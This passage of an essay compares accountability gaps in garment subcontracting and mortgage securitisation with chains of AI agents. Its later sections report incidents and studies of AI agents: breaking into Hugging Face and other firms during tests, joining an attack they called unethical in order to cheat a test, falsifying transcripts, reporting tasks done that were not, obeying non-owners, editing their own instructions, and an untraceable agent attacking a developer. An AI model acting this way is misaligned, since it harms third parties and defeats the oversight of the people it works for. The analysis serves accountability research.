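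The union signed its first contract with a jobber in 1922, but jobbers soon moved orders to non-union shops in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The agreements began to work in the 1930s, when new federal laws strengthened unions and the union could bargain with whole associations of jobbers. It settled wages with them first, then copied the terms into its contracts with the contractors.

The jobber had to pay the contractor enough to cover the union wage, plus a reasonable amount for overhead and profit. If the agreed piece rates on a dress came to $2, the jobber and contractor could haggle over the overhead and profit but not over the $2, and an arbitrator settled disputes. The union also employed industrial engineers who could calculate how long a dress took to sew. The Accord's price clause contains no such figure for labor.

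Each jobber also had to register its contractors for the length of the agreement, typically three years. It could use only unionized contractors, and only as many as it needed. It had to share work evenly among them and could drop one only for poor quality or late delivery. If a contractor failed to pay its workers, the jobber was liable for part of the wages. The jobber paid pension, health insurance and holiday contributions directly into union-run funds, so a contractor's bankruptcy could not wipe out these benefits.

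Anner and colleagues credit the jobbers' agreements with turning a notorious industry into one with safe jobs and decent pay. In 1959 Congress was about to ban contracts, including these agreements, in which an employer promises a union not to deal with certain other firms. Even Senator Barry Goldwater, a conservative from a retailing family, defended the agreements, saying "I have seen sweatshops disappear", and Congress exempted the clothing industry. But the agreements probably deserve only part of the credit, because federal law also introduced a minimum wage and overtime pay in 1938, and unions were growing everywhere.

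They failed when production moved beyond the union's reach. In late 1961 Judy Bond, a blouse maker and one of the union's largest New York employers, left the employers' association, locked out its workers and moved most of its production to Alabama. Other firms moved to the South, then to Mexico and the Caribbean, and the system collapsed towards the end of the century.

Anner and colleagues argue that buyers have squeezed suppliers ever since. The inflation-adjusted price that American importers paid per square metre of clothing fell by 48% between 1989 and 2010. Over the same period, the average workers' rights score in the 20 countries that exported the most clothing to the United States fell from 1.33 to 0.33, on a scale from 0 to 2. These parallel declines are weak evidence that one caused the other, especially since import quotas ended during that time. A US Department of Labor programme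 around 2000, which made clothing companies monitor their contractors, provides better evidence. According to Anner and colleagues, the programme reduced minimum-wage violations, and its data suggested that a contractor's ability to renegotiate prices mattered more than the best monitoring.

A brand that pays more on its own has a harder time. Alta Gracia, a university-branded clothing line launched in 2010, paid its Dominican workers 3.5 times the prevailing wage in the country's export clothing factories, but struggled to make a profit because bookshops stocked less of it than expected. Its competitors paid far less, whereas the jobbers' agreements bound competing firms alike. Few contracts now bind brands in this way, according to LSE's *Enforceable brand agreements the solution to the problem* (2024), which gives the Accord and the Fair Food Program as the prominent examples. Under the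 Fair Food Program, companies such as McDonald's pay an extra penny per pound of Florida tomatoes towards the pickers' income.

### Laws in California, France and Germany

California tried to do by law what the union had done by contract. Under an earlier state rule, a buyer could owe a contractor's workers their unpaid wages if it unreasonably cut the price when it knew, or should have known, that the cut would leave the contractor unable to pay the minimum wage. But retailers could escape the state's wage guarantee by ordering through a middleman. SB 62, in force since January 2022, closed this gap by making brands liable for the unpaid wages of the people who sew their clothes, however many contractors stand between them. If a Los Angeles workshop that sews only for one brand closes owing 30 workers $4,000 each, the brand owes them $120,000, even if it has never heard of the workshop.

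The early evidence on SB 62 is discouraging. The US Department of Labor found wage violations at 80% of the Southern California garment firms it surveyed in 2022, compared with 85% in 2016. Much of the work in the 2022 survey probably predated the law, so the figure does not show that the law has failed. The law also covers wages but not fires, and applies only to clothes made in California.

France's vigilance law of 2017 covers more kinds of harm but fewer companies. Firms with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, must publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious abuses by their subsidiaries and by suppliers with whom they have an established commercial relationship. Victims can sue for damages, but they have to prove that a proper plan would have prevented the harm. The widow of a worker at an unapproved workshop in Dhaka would have to show that the law covered the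 workshop and that a better plan by the French company would have led to its gate being unlocked. The first judgment on the merits, in December 2023, ordered the postal company La Poste to improve its plan but awarded no damages.

Germany's supply-chain act, in force since 2023, relies on a regulator that can impose fines, and it creates no new right to compensation. Companies must always look for risks at their direct suppliers, but their duties extend to indirect suppliers only when they have substantiated knowledge of a violation (Brunk 2026, *Civil Law Issues Regarding the Implementation of the EU Supply Chain Directive*). This rule is easier for companies to follow, but it gives them a reason not to ask which subcontractors sew the clothes for their direct suppliers.

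### The suits against KiK and Loblaw

Victims have also sued brands under ordinary law. In 2015 a survivor of the fire at Ali Enterprises and three parents of workers who died there sued KiK in Dortmund, asking for €30,000 each. European courts normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, so the German judges applied Pakistani law. In January 2019 they dismissed the case because the deadline for such claims had passed, without deciding whether KiK owed the workers a duty of care. KiK had agreed in 2016 to pay the victims about $5 million in a settlement that the International Labour Organization helped arrange.

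The victims of Rana Plaza sued Loblaw and its auditor, Bureau Veritas, in Ontario for C$2 billion. A judge dismissed the case in 2017, an appeal court agreed in 2018, and the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear it in 2019. Bangladeshi law governed the claims, and its one-year deadline had passed for most of them. The courts also held that buying the clothes and setting standards for suppliers did not give Loblaw a duty to protect the workers, because it controlled neither their employer nor the building.

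A longer deadline could have saved the KiK case, but it would not have helped the Loblaw claimants. English law leaves more room for claims of this kind. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), the UK Supreme Court allowed villagers to sue the British parent company of a Zambian copper mine over pollution from the mine. According to the law firm Watson Farley & Williams, claimants can use that case to argue that a company voluntarily assumed a duty of care for its group or supply chain. Companies that supervise their suppliers closely are more exposed to this argument.

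### The European directive

The European Union's due diligence directive of 2024 would have removed some of these obstacles. It required large companies to find and address human-rights and environmental harms in their supply chains, and made them liable for damage if they intentionally or negligently failed to prevent or end those harms. Companies were not liable for damage caused only by their business partners. In February 2026, Directive (EU) 2026/470 reduced the number of companies covered and cut back their liability. The table draws on Brunk and on EAPIL's *EP's First Reading on the Proposal to Amend the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2025), a summary by specialists in cross-border law.

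| | Directive of 2024 | After the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover |
| Non-EU companies covered | More than €450 million in turnover within the EU | More than €1.5 billion in turnover within the EU |
| Liability to victims | A common EU rule | Each country's own law |
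| Foreign law | Liability rules had to apply even if another country's law governed the claim | Each country decides |
| Suits by unions and campaign groups for victims | Countries had to allow them | Each country decides |

The German government estimates that 150 companies based in Germany will meet the new thresholds, compared with about 5,000 now subject to the German act. The aid organisation Misereor puts the number at 120, down from 2,700 under the original directive, according to Haufe's *Änderungen an der CSDDD durch das Omnibus-Paket* ("Changes to the due diligence directive through the omnibus package"). Countries have until July 2028 to write the directive into national law, and companies must comply from July 2029. Fines cannot exceed 3% of worldwide turnover.

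In the recitals, which give the reasons for the amendments, the EU cites a report on competitiveness that called the due diligence rules "a major source of regulatory burden". The EU also argues that the largest companies have the most influence over their suppliers and the most money to spend on checking them. It justifies removing the common liability rule by subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member countries cannot do the job well enough themselves. Member countries must still ensure that victims receive full compensation if a company is held liable.

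Critics doubt that countries will fill the gap. Human Rights Watch's *Robust Guidelines for EU Companies Vital to Accountability Law* (2026) blames lobbying by European and American companies, especially in the fossil fuel industry. Rühl's *The King is Dead, Long Live the King* (2026) urges countries to create liability anyway and ensure that victims can claim damages effectively in European courts. Tageblatt's *Gutachten warnt vor Rechtsvakuum bei Unternehmenshaftung in Luxemburg* (2026) reported that a legal opinion in Luxembourg warned of a legal vacuum because the country has no specific liability rules for these duties.

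Lawyers also disagree about what the remaining provisions require. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU/Germany legal opinion civil law issues related to CSDDD transposition* sets out the prevailing view, that countries no longer have to make companies liable. Others argue that this view leaves several of those provisions without any purpose, so the duty to compensate must mean more than "if national law happens to provide for it".

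Others think most of the directive has survived. *Only Half Thrown Under the Bus* (Schönfelder and Streibelt, 2025) argues that the duties on companies remain strong, though it criticises the cut in the number of companies covered and the failure to clarify liability. According to Loyens & Loeff's *ACM Gives The Green Light To The Dutch CSDDD Implementation* (2026), the Dutch regulator that will enforce the directive also believes the amendments narrowed its scope but left its substance largely intact. Brunk points out that the directive, unlike the German act, gives companies the same duties for direct and indirect suppliers, so they gain less by not knowing who their indirect suppliers are.

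The cost argument is a better case for simplifying paperwork than for removing liability. Brunk himself wonders whether fewer rules with stronger enforcement would have been enough, and cites a proposal to replace the regulatory duties with civil liability. The subsidiarity argument is also weak for this kind of harm. After another collapse like Rana Plaza, two people working side by side could have different rights because one was sewing for a German brand and the other for a Dutch one. If neither country overrides foreign law, a new case against KiK could again depend on a filing deadline under Pakistani law.

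But the old rule would not have guaranteed payment. Brands would have argued that the factory alone had caused the harm, and the victims would have had to show otherwise. Nobody tested the rule in court.

### Borrowers and the buyers of their loans

In the mortgage chain the injured party is the borrower, and the law usually protects the firms above her. Suppose the hairdresser's broker told her that her payments would never rise, but the contract she signed includes a large increase after two years. If the original lender still owned the loan, she could use the deception as a defence against paying. But under an old rule of commercial law, someone who buys a loan for value, in good faith and without notice of a problem, known as a holder in due course, can collect it free of most such defences. The trust that bought her loan can therefore take her house, and she has to pursue the broker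 or a lender that may, like New Century, be bankrupt.

The rule has a reasonable purpose. An investor cannot know what a broker told a borrower in a living room, and investors will pay more for loans that come without disputes, which should make borrowing cheaper. But the trust or its arranger can refuse to buy from lenders with a bad record, while the hairdresser can do nothing about those lenders.

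There are several exceptions. A buyer cannot enforce a forged signature, for example. Since the 1970s a Federal Trade Commission rule has required many consumer loans for goods and services to carry a notice that the borrower can raise her claims against whoever holds the loan. She can recover no more than she has paid. The rule covers typical dealer-arranged car loans but not home mortgages. A 1994 law made the buyers of especially expensive home loans liable for the lender's violations, with a limit on damages. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a borrower facing foreclosure can reduce what she owes if the original lender did not check that she could afford the loan, even if someone else now owns it.

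### Georgia's law of 2002

Georgia went much further with its Fair Lending Act, in force from 1 October 2002. The act let borrowers who said they were victims of predatory lending sue whoever had bought the loan, including the holders of mortgage securities, according to the American Land Title Association's *Georgia rewires anti-predatory lending law* (2003). In a letter to Standard & Poor's, Fort (2003), the state senator who helped pass the act, called it the strongest such law in the country.

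Some buyers backed away at once. Freddie Mac restricted its purchases of Georgia loans from November (Robinson, 2002, *Freddie Nixes Georgia High Cost Loans*). In January 2003 Standard & Poor's announced that it would no longer rate deals containing loans covered by the law, saying that neither extra financial protection nor a different legal structure could shield investors from the liability (Inman News, 2003, *S&P to reject some Georgia loans*). Fitch also refused to rate securities that might include such loans. Moody's called the risk of including high-cost Georgia loans "prohibitively high" and objected to "potentially unlimited punitive damages" (National Mortgage News, *Citing GFLA, Moody's hikes scrutiny of liability*).

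The objection to unlimited damages was sound. Suppose a $500 million pool has a $25 million class of securities that absorbs the first losses. A rating agency can use past defaults to estimate whether ordinary losses will exceed $25 million. But a single $30 million jury award over one $200,000 loan would wipe out the class, and past defaults wouldn't help the agency estimate the likelihood of such an award.

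But the agency's proposed remedies went beyond a limit on damages. It said it would be satisfied if Georgia removed the buyers' liability altogether or exempted the trusts, according to National Mortgage News' *S&P cites possible fixes for GFLA*. Either change would have left the borrower to seek payment from the original lender, often the party least able to pay. The arrangers, who paid the agencies, had an obvious interest in the same outcome.

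The governor signed an amendment on 7 March, five weeks after the refusal took effect. The amended law covered far fewer loans and left only the buyers of high-cost loans liable, according to National Mortgage News' *S&P will rate deals with Georgia loans*. Standard & Poor's resumed rating but excluded loans made between October and the amendment, because the change was not retroactive.

Georgia is therefore good evidence that investors will avoid a liability nobody can measure, but weak evidence about how they respond to limited liability. Investors have bought securities backed by car loans for decades, although borrowers can raise their claims against the trusts that hold many of those loans. Because that liability is limited, buyers can price the risk. The limit may also leave a borrower undercompensated, since a refund of her payments will not make up for losing a house.

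### How firms respond

A firm that becomes liable for a dangerous supplier may pay for repairs or stop buying from the supplier. A 2010 American law required listed companies to disclose whether certain minerals in their products came from Congo or its neighbours. Many buyers then avoided the region, and miners with no connection to armed groups lost income. The law was only one cause of their losses, because the Congolese government also suspended mining in the east for six months. The law also made no one liable, since it required only disclosure, but the response to it showed that buyers may find it cheaper to avoid a whole region than to tell good suppliers from bad.

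The jobbers' agreements dealt with this by forbidding jobbers to drop a contractor except for poor quality or late delivery. The EU now takes a milder approach, under which a company should suspend its relationship with a supplier linked to severe harm once everything else has failed, and keep working towards a solution. ClientEarth's *Sustainability Due Diligence after the Omnibus* records that the 2024 directive could also have required the company to end the relationship, and that the amendments dropped this requirement. The milder approach protects workers from losing their jobs because a brand is cautious, but a supplier that expects its customers to return may be slower to fix problems.

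Firms can also reduce their liability by limiting their control over suppliers. Anner and colleagues report that brands often say they cannot correct violations at a factory because they buy too little of its output. That may be true, but the brand decides how to spread its orders. If it buys 5% of the output of each of 20 similar factories, it has little influence over any of them, but if it placed the same orders with one factory, it would be the only customer. Under the reasoning in the Loblaw case, the brand with 20 suppliers is also less likely to be held liable. SB 62 avoids this problem because the brand owes the wages whether or not it had any control. The brand then has a reason to use fewer contractors and watch them more closely, if the extra care costs less than the wages it might owe.

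A firm's remaining option is to leave the place where the rule applies. Judy Bond did this in 1961, and some lenders were withdrawing from Georgia in 2003, according to AccessWDUN's *Some lenders leaving Georgia because of predatory lending law*. That report came out at the height of the dispute and does not establish how many left or for how long. Since Bubb and Kaufman detected no effect on the share of loans sold, the lasting damage may have been smaller than feared.

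Where a rule applies affects how easily a firm can escape it. California's law depends on where the clothes are sewn, so a brand can avoid it by moving the sewing to Mexico. The EU directive covers foreign companies according to their sales in Europe, so a brand that sells there cannot avoid it by changing factories. But a clothing company with €1 billion in turnover is now outside the directive wherever it sells, even though it can place orders with as many workshops as its larger rivals.

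## How chains of AI agents resemble these cases and differ from them

The laws in California, France and Germany all assume that the parties in a chain are people or companies, which a court can name and order to pay. An AI agent is neither. Applying the experience of garment subcontractors, mortgage lenders and shell companies to AI agents therefore depends on an argument from analogy, which has three premises:

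1. In those chains, the person harmed often lost at least one of four things: a party she could identify, a party that knew of the danger, decision-makers with something to lose, or a liable party able to pay.
2. The hand-overs caused much of this loss, so poverty, greed or bad law in a particular trade cannot fully explain it.
3. AI agents hand work to one another in a way that is similar in the respects that matter.

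If all three are true, chains of AI agents will tend to break the same conditions unless somebody prevents it.

The cases support the claim about losses well, although each trade lost a different combination. They support the claim about causes less well. In the laboratory, one intermediary was enough to shift blame. But over half of the garment factories in the study never used an unauthorized workshop, and American lenders sold about the same share of their mortgages in the quiet year of 1993 as in the disastrous year of 2006. Chains make these failures possible, while prices, pay and supervision affect how often they happen.

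The comparison with AI agents is the least certain part. A garment subcontractor has its own files, its own bank account and its own reasons for keeping quiet. When a travel company's agent starts five sub-agents on the company's computers, the company holds all the files and pays all the bills, so the chain resembles a single firm more than a supply chain. If the same agent hires agents run by five other companies, every hand-over is from one firm to another. Each of the four conditions therefore needs its own test, and it helps to ask whether the gap behind each failure lay between AI agents or between the people and firms around them.

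### How many agents are there?

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical householder in 2030 who accepts an app's offer to speed up her internet connection. The app's agent starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small, cheap agents. Three months later the FBI comes to her door because her home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, an outside service says that its agents only relayed data, and nobody claims the agent that approved the change.

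The original and its 17 copies could count as one agent, because they started out identical, or as 18, because each had its own task and memory. Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity ties each action to a human principal, much as banks must tie each payment to a customer. Thick identity sorts the agents themselves into lasting units with stable goals. They think the law needs both, because people cannot supervise everything their agents do, and a penalty meant for one agent deters nothing if it falls on another.

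A victim who wants an explanation and compensation needs only thin identity. If she can establish whom the agents were working for, she doesn't have to know whether one or 18 of them used the contractor's network. Establishing this is easy when one company runs all the agents, but hard in the householder's case, because agents from several companies took part.

AI agents can be harder to trace than shell companies, because a shell company stays on a register after its owner has vanished, while a sub-agent that has finished its task leaves only the records its operator kept. They can be easier to trace when a business sells access to the model, because it normally bills an account for each use, which gives an investigator somewhere to start. Someone who runs a freely available model on their own computer leaves no such account.

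In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Pearson calls an agent untethered when nobody can usefully trace its actions to a legally accountable person or institution. Some owners set agents loose deliberately. Others may die, live beyond the reach of the courts, or put the agent inside a shell company. Pearson also expects some chains of agents to grow so long that nobody can connect the last agent to whoever created the first. Only this last route requires delegation between agents.

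### Instructions that lose their purpose

Suppose a school asks an AI agent to book a coach for a trip for at most £400. The agent asks a second agent for the cheapest 50-seat coach on that date, and the second asks a third to book the lowest quote. The operator with the lowest quote saves money by skipping brake inspections. None of the three instructions is improper, and the third agent has no information that children will be on board.

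Tomašev and colleagues explain this kind of failure with a term from the study of organisations, the zone of indifference, which is the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without considering whether they are right. Safety training and standing instructions set the limits of this zone for today's AI agents, which comply unless a request clearly breaks a rule. A small misunderstanding can then spread through a long chain, with each agent acting as an "unthinking router". Sub-agents may also fail to object because language models tend to agree with whoever instructs them, and a capable agent may misjudge what a weaker one can do.

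This is only a prediction about long chains. It fits the die-roll experiment, in which machines followed far more of the instructions to cheat than people did. But people have a zone of indifference too. Quality checkers in the garment trade, for example, visited unapproved workshops and looked only at the clothes.

A chain of AI agents can be much easier to reconstruct than a chain of factories, provided that the companies running it keep logs and will share them. The middleman in the garment study did not record the workshops' addresses until after Rana Plaza. AI agents usually instruct one another in text, on computers that can save every word at little cost. If the school's three agents kept logs, an investigator could quickly find the hand-over where the children were left out of the instructions.

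Searching logs for harm that nobody has reported costs far more. After the incidents of mid-2026, OpenAI began working back through its records month by month. The review covers 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) and costs more than US$500,000 a day, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*. OpenAI has notified over 100 organisations as a result, so the records contained what the victims needed to know, but nobody had looked for weeks or months.

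### Agents of Chaos

Logs can also be wrong. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI agents that used OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to chat, files and other software. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus. Each had an owner, its own virtual computer, a lasting memory and an email account, and could talk to other people and agents on a chat server. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail.

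The paper describes eleven failures in detail. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and passed unsafe practices to one another. Impersonators could deceive some agents about who their principal was. In a dispute over keeping something confidential, one agent that had no tool for deleting emails disabled its email program altogether, without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone.

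In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed that it had not. This may be the most important result for accountability. An owner who reads such a report is in the position of a mortgage investor who read a false disclosure, since anyone further up the chain can rely on it in good faith. The effect resembles concealment, although Shapira and colleagues make no claim about what the agents intended and use words such as "believed" only as shorthand for behaviour.

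The agents could also edit the files that held their own operating instructions. Someone investigating a harm therefore cannot assume that the owner wrote the instructions she finds, unless the system saved earlier versions.

The study shows that these failures can happen but not how often, because the researchers were trying to cause them and the agents had few restrictions. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely acted on their own initiative even when their owners told them to. Faulty scheduling software may partly explain this, but the agents still needed explicit instructions after the researchers fixed their setup. Some attempts to cause failures did not work. Agents refused to help with forged email or tamper with data, and in one case they consulted each other about a suspicious request. An agent in a chain can therefore sometimes stop a bad instruction,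 but six agents are too few to show how often.

### Nothing to lose and no money to pay

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) point out in *No One to Blame* that nobody can sue an AI system, imprison it or make it feel remorse. A mortgage broker who arranged bad loans risked at least his reputation, whereas a sub-agent may no longer exist when someone notices the harm.

Arbel and colleagues reply that agents do pursue goals, whether or not they are conscious, and that a penalty that interferes with those goals could change their behaviour. Pearson is more cautious, because a penalty deters only something that will still exist when the penalty arrives and will be worse off because of it. An agent is essentially a program that repeatedly calls a language model. The same program can call several models, and the same model can serve many programs, so the penalty may not fall on whatever made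 the decision. Pearson's doubt seems decisive for short-lived sub-agents but weaker for an agent that runs for months with its own memory and budget.

An AI agent also cannot legally own anything, so it is completely judgment-proof. It has no financial reason to take care, much as the contractor with few assets had little reason to pay for a second staircase.

The law does not treat an AI agent as a separate person, and this can help the victim. Limited liability protects the owner of a shell company because the company is a separate legal person. A firm cannot pass a debt to its AI agents in the same way, however many it has. The victim still has to show that the firm is liable, but she does not have to work her way up through the agents one by one. She loses this advantage when the next agent belongs to another company, or when the owner puts his agent into a company with no money. Proposals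 to give agents their own legal identity would also have to preserve this advantage.

### Speed, cheap links and shared models

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, researchers at METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI, examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. At 30 seconds each, one person would need 73 eight-hour days to read them. A garment inspector who visits once a year has a reasonable chance of catching a hazard that has been there for months, but a supervisor who reads agents' messages the next morning may be too late.

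Adding links to a chain of AI agents also costs very little. Each human intermediary needs a margin, and a shirt that sells for $3.00 cannot support many intermediaries, whereas a sub-agent needs only computing power. Arbel and colleagues cite a claim by the developer of Kimi K2.5 that the model can direct up to 100 sub-agents.

Because adding an agent costs little, chains of agents might grow wider instead of longer. If an agent started 100 sub-agents and each of those started 100 more, 10,000 agents would be working two hand-overs from the top. A human organisation in which each manager supervises ten people would need four hand-overs to reach that many workers. With fewer hand-overs, more warnings should reach the top. But the agent at the top would have to handle 100 reports at once, and Tomašev and colleagues note that the number of subordinates an overseer can handle depends on how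 complex and critical the work is. An overloaded supervisor would probably miss more warnings.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, which changes how many warnings get lost. If a model notices 80% of warnings and always overlooks the other 20%, every copy will overlook the same 20%.

| | Agents that fail independently | Copies that fail alike |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that survive five hand-overs | 33% | 80% |
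| Hazards that two checkers both miss | 4% | 20% |

Identical agents are better at passing messages along and worse at checking one another. Real copies will fall between the two columns because each has different information.

A blind spot in a model would also appear in every chain that uses it, much as the mistaken belief about house prices ran through the whole mortgage market. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, list this sameness among the new dangers of AI supply chains. They argue that these chains lack the spare capacity and separable parts that let an ordinary manufacturer find and replace a faulty component. They also note that one model's output often becomes another's training data. Different sources can produce the same output, so an investigator cannot always trace an error to its origin, even with a complete log of the final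 task.

The Hugging Face incident gives some evidence that agents fail in the same way. Of the 533 agents active on the agents' message board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. These agents ran on only a few models, but they were also reading one another's messages, so it is hard to tell whether they joined because of shared flaws or because they persuaded one another.

### Engineers who thought harm was someone else's job

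People in AI were losing track of responsibility before agents began to delegate. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers and researchers from companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees usually accepted that AI systems could do harm, but thought the next or previous person in the chain should deal with it.

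Their reasons depended on where they worked. One who built general-purpose tools compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machines whose customer used one to make gun barrels. "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun," he said. An engineer who assembled translation software for demonstrations thought the client who put it into service was ultimately responsible. The technical lead of a company selling virtual-reality services to defence clients was relieved that program managers dealt with the customers.

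Widder and Nafus trace these attitudes partly to modularity, dividing software into parts so that people can work on one without understanding the rest. This speeds up work, but nobody has to think about the whole. Hopkins and colleagues say that AI supply chains are not modular enough. Both claims can be right, because engineers may treat a shared model as a separate part while its faults spread to everything built on it.

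The interviews are modest evidence because the sample was small, the researchers found some participants through existing contacts, and what people say about their responsibilities may differ from what they do. The interviews also predate today's agents. Still, the gaps participants described are entirely between people, so better communication between AI agents would not close them.

### Who knew about the Hugging Face breach

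OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes a series of warnings. By late May, an internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board and agents getting internet access they were not supposed to have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and found the agents using a message board, but the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the test.

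On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service. The responders took the service offline and reported the flaw to its maker the next day. The tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand how significant it was. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

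Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. After another alarm on 19 July, OpenAI's staff found evidence that their own agents were involved. They told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. What the responders knew on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, did not reach anyone who would stop the tests. This is Thompson's problem of many hands inside one company, and it could have happened with a dangerous machine without AI.

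There was also a chain of delegation between the agents, with no human principal at the top. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of them on. Nine of the 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled had received work that originated with that agent. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they joined because they expected it to help other agents cheat on the test. They had a stake in the score but not in the harm, like the recruiter who earned a flat fee for every driver she placed.

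The knowledge was therefore in the transcripts, but no person read them in time. Courts often treat what a human employee learns at work as known to the employer. Whether they would treat an AI agent's written reasoning the same way is an open question. A company that expected them to would have a strong reason to read that reasoning or to stop keeping it.

All 1,200 agents came from one company, OpenAI, which had both made the models and chosen how to use them. Pearson calls the tether in this case short because Hugging Face would know whom to sue. Most victims would lack that advantage.

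The public explanation was incomplete. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues, who took no payment, more than a thousand transcripts and six days on its premises. The investigators found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. But OpenAI could redact confidential information, and it asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their remit also excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident. The independent account therefore covers mainly what the agents did, and the public depends on OpenAI to learn most of what its staff knew and when. In Bovens's terms, the investigators could ask some questions but could not impose consequences.

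### Tests run by a contractor

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs. It found three incidents in which a model that was supposed to break into software built for the test broke into a real company instead, according to PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that neither Anthropic nor the companies had noticed the breach before that week. Anthropic said that Irregular, a contractor it had hired to help test its models, had given the models internet access because of a "misunderstanding". It told Irregular and the three companies on Monday 27 July and the public that Thursday, but declined to name the companies, so their customers cannot tell whether the breach affected them.

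A week later Meta reported a similar breach, which it blamed on a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Irregular replied that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed, and that Irregular had alerted Meta to it, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Model’s Hack Mirrors Previous OpenAI and Anthropic Security Breaches*. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had also compromised an outside organisation during testing with Irregular. The Hugging Face breach was different because OpenAI ran that test in its own environment. Irregular said that no model had escaped from a sealed environment and that it had no "current open issues".

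The failure in these cases arose between two firms, each of which could have checked whether the test environment had internet access. It did not depend on one AI agent delegating to another. Meta's explanation may be accurate, but it resembles a clothing brand's statement that a supplier used the wrong workshop. Meta chose the contractor, and its own model broke into the other company's system. Sharing a contractor had much the same effect as sharing a model, because one faulty arrangement caused trouble for several laboratories.

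### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public parts of a statistics service run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Its task was to research public spending on skin medicines in Victoria. It saw no individual patient records, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*.

OpenAI says it discovered this in mid-August, but it did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 12 weeks after the event, when it sent a short email to a public address for reporting security flaws. The email described "a security vulnerability identified during our review of OpenAI model activity" and recommended that the service's staff investigate it. This wording might be reasonable from a stranger who had found the flaw, but OpenAI's own agent had used it, and the email emphasized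 the victim's mistake. OpenAI later said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

The government was slow too. Official emails and text messages show delays and worries in Canberra, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Here too the accounts describe a single agent, so delegation between agents cannot explain the delay. For nearly four weeks, people who knew which government to call had the information. The victim could identify the company, which had the money to pay for any damage. But the victim learned too late to close the hole in June. Executives from OpenAI and three other AI companies were later due to appear before a parliamentary committee in Sydney, which can at least demand a public explanation.

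### An agent whose owner nobody could find

In all these incidents, large companies were training or testing their own models, and they had records to search and reputations to protect. Incidents are much less likely to become public when nobody keeps logs or the agent's owner is a private individual. Human firms therefore look like the usual source of trouble partly because they are the ones that disclosed these cases.

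Nguyen and colleagues examine a case of the other kind. An OpenClaw agent using an invented human identity attacked the maintainer of an open-source software project who had rejected its code, and its operator could not be identified. Nguyen and colleagues checked OpenClaw against 20 conditions that they think make accountability impossible, and found 17. They worked from public documents about a single system, so the number matters less than their main claim, that no effort can achieve accountability while such an arrangement lasts. They accept that changing the arrangement could make accountability possible.

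This agent had no long chain above it, but the person who had set it running was hidden, like the owner behind a shell company. The maintainer could see what the agent had done but had nobody to question about it.

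## Which remedies carry over to chains of AI agents

Even if the software maintainer had learned who started the OpenClaw agent, that person might not have been able to pay him. In a longer chain, the party at fault and the party with money can easily be different.

Suppose the owner of a mail-order seed company asks her AI assistant to move the company's records to cheaper storage. The assistant hires an agent run by firm B, a data-services company, for $400. B's agent hires a sub-agent to do the copying. The sub-agent's operator works alone and has $10,000. The sub-agent deletes the records and every backup, and the seed company loses $2 million.

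If every agent in the chain kept a perfect log, she could trace the deletion to the operator in an afternoon, and he might admit everything. She would still recover only $10,000, or half a cent for each dollar she lost. To recover more, she would need one of the other remedies tried on human chains, and most of these now have a proposed version for AI agents.

### Liability firebreaks

Tomašev and colleagues propose a liability firebreak, a point in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything the agents below it do or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. An AI agent owns nothing, so its operator has to cover any liability it accepts. With a firebreak at B, the seed company recovers the whole $2 million if B is solvent.

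B might owe her something even without a firebreak. In the same framework, liability passes up the chain of contracts, so her side claims from B, and B claims from the operator it hired. But if B's terms limit its liability to its fee, as software contracts often do, she gets $400 from B. A firebreak removes that limit, because it requires B to accept full liability.

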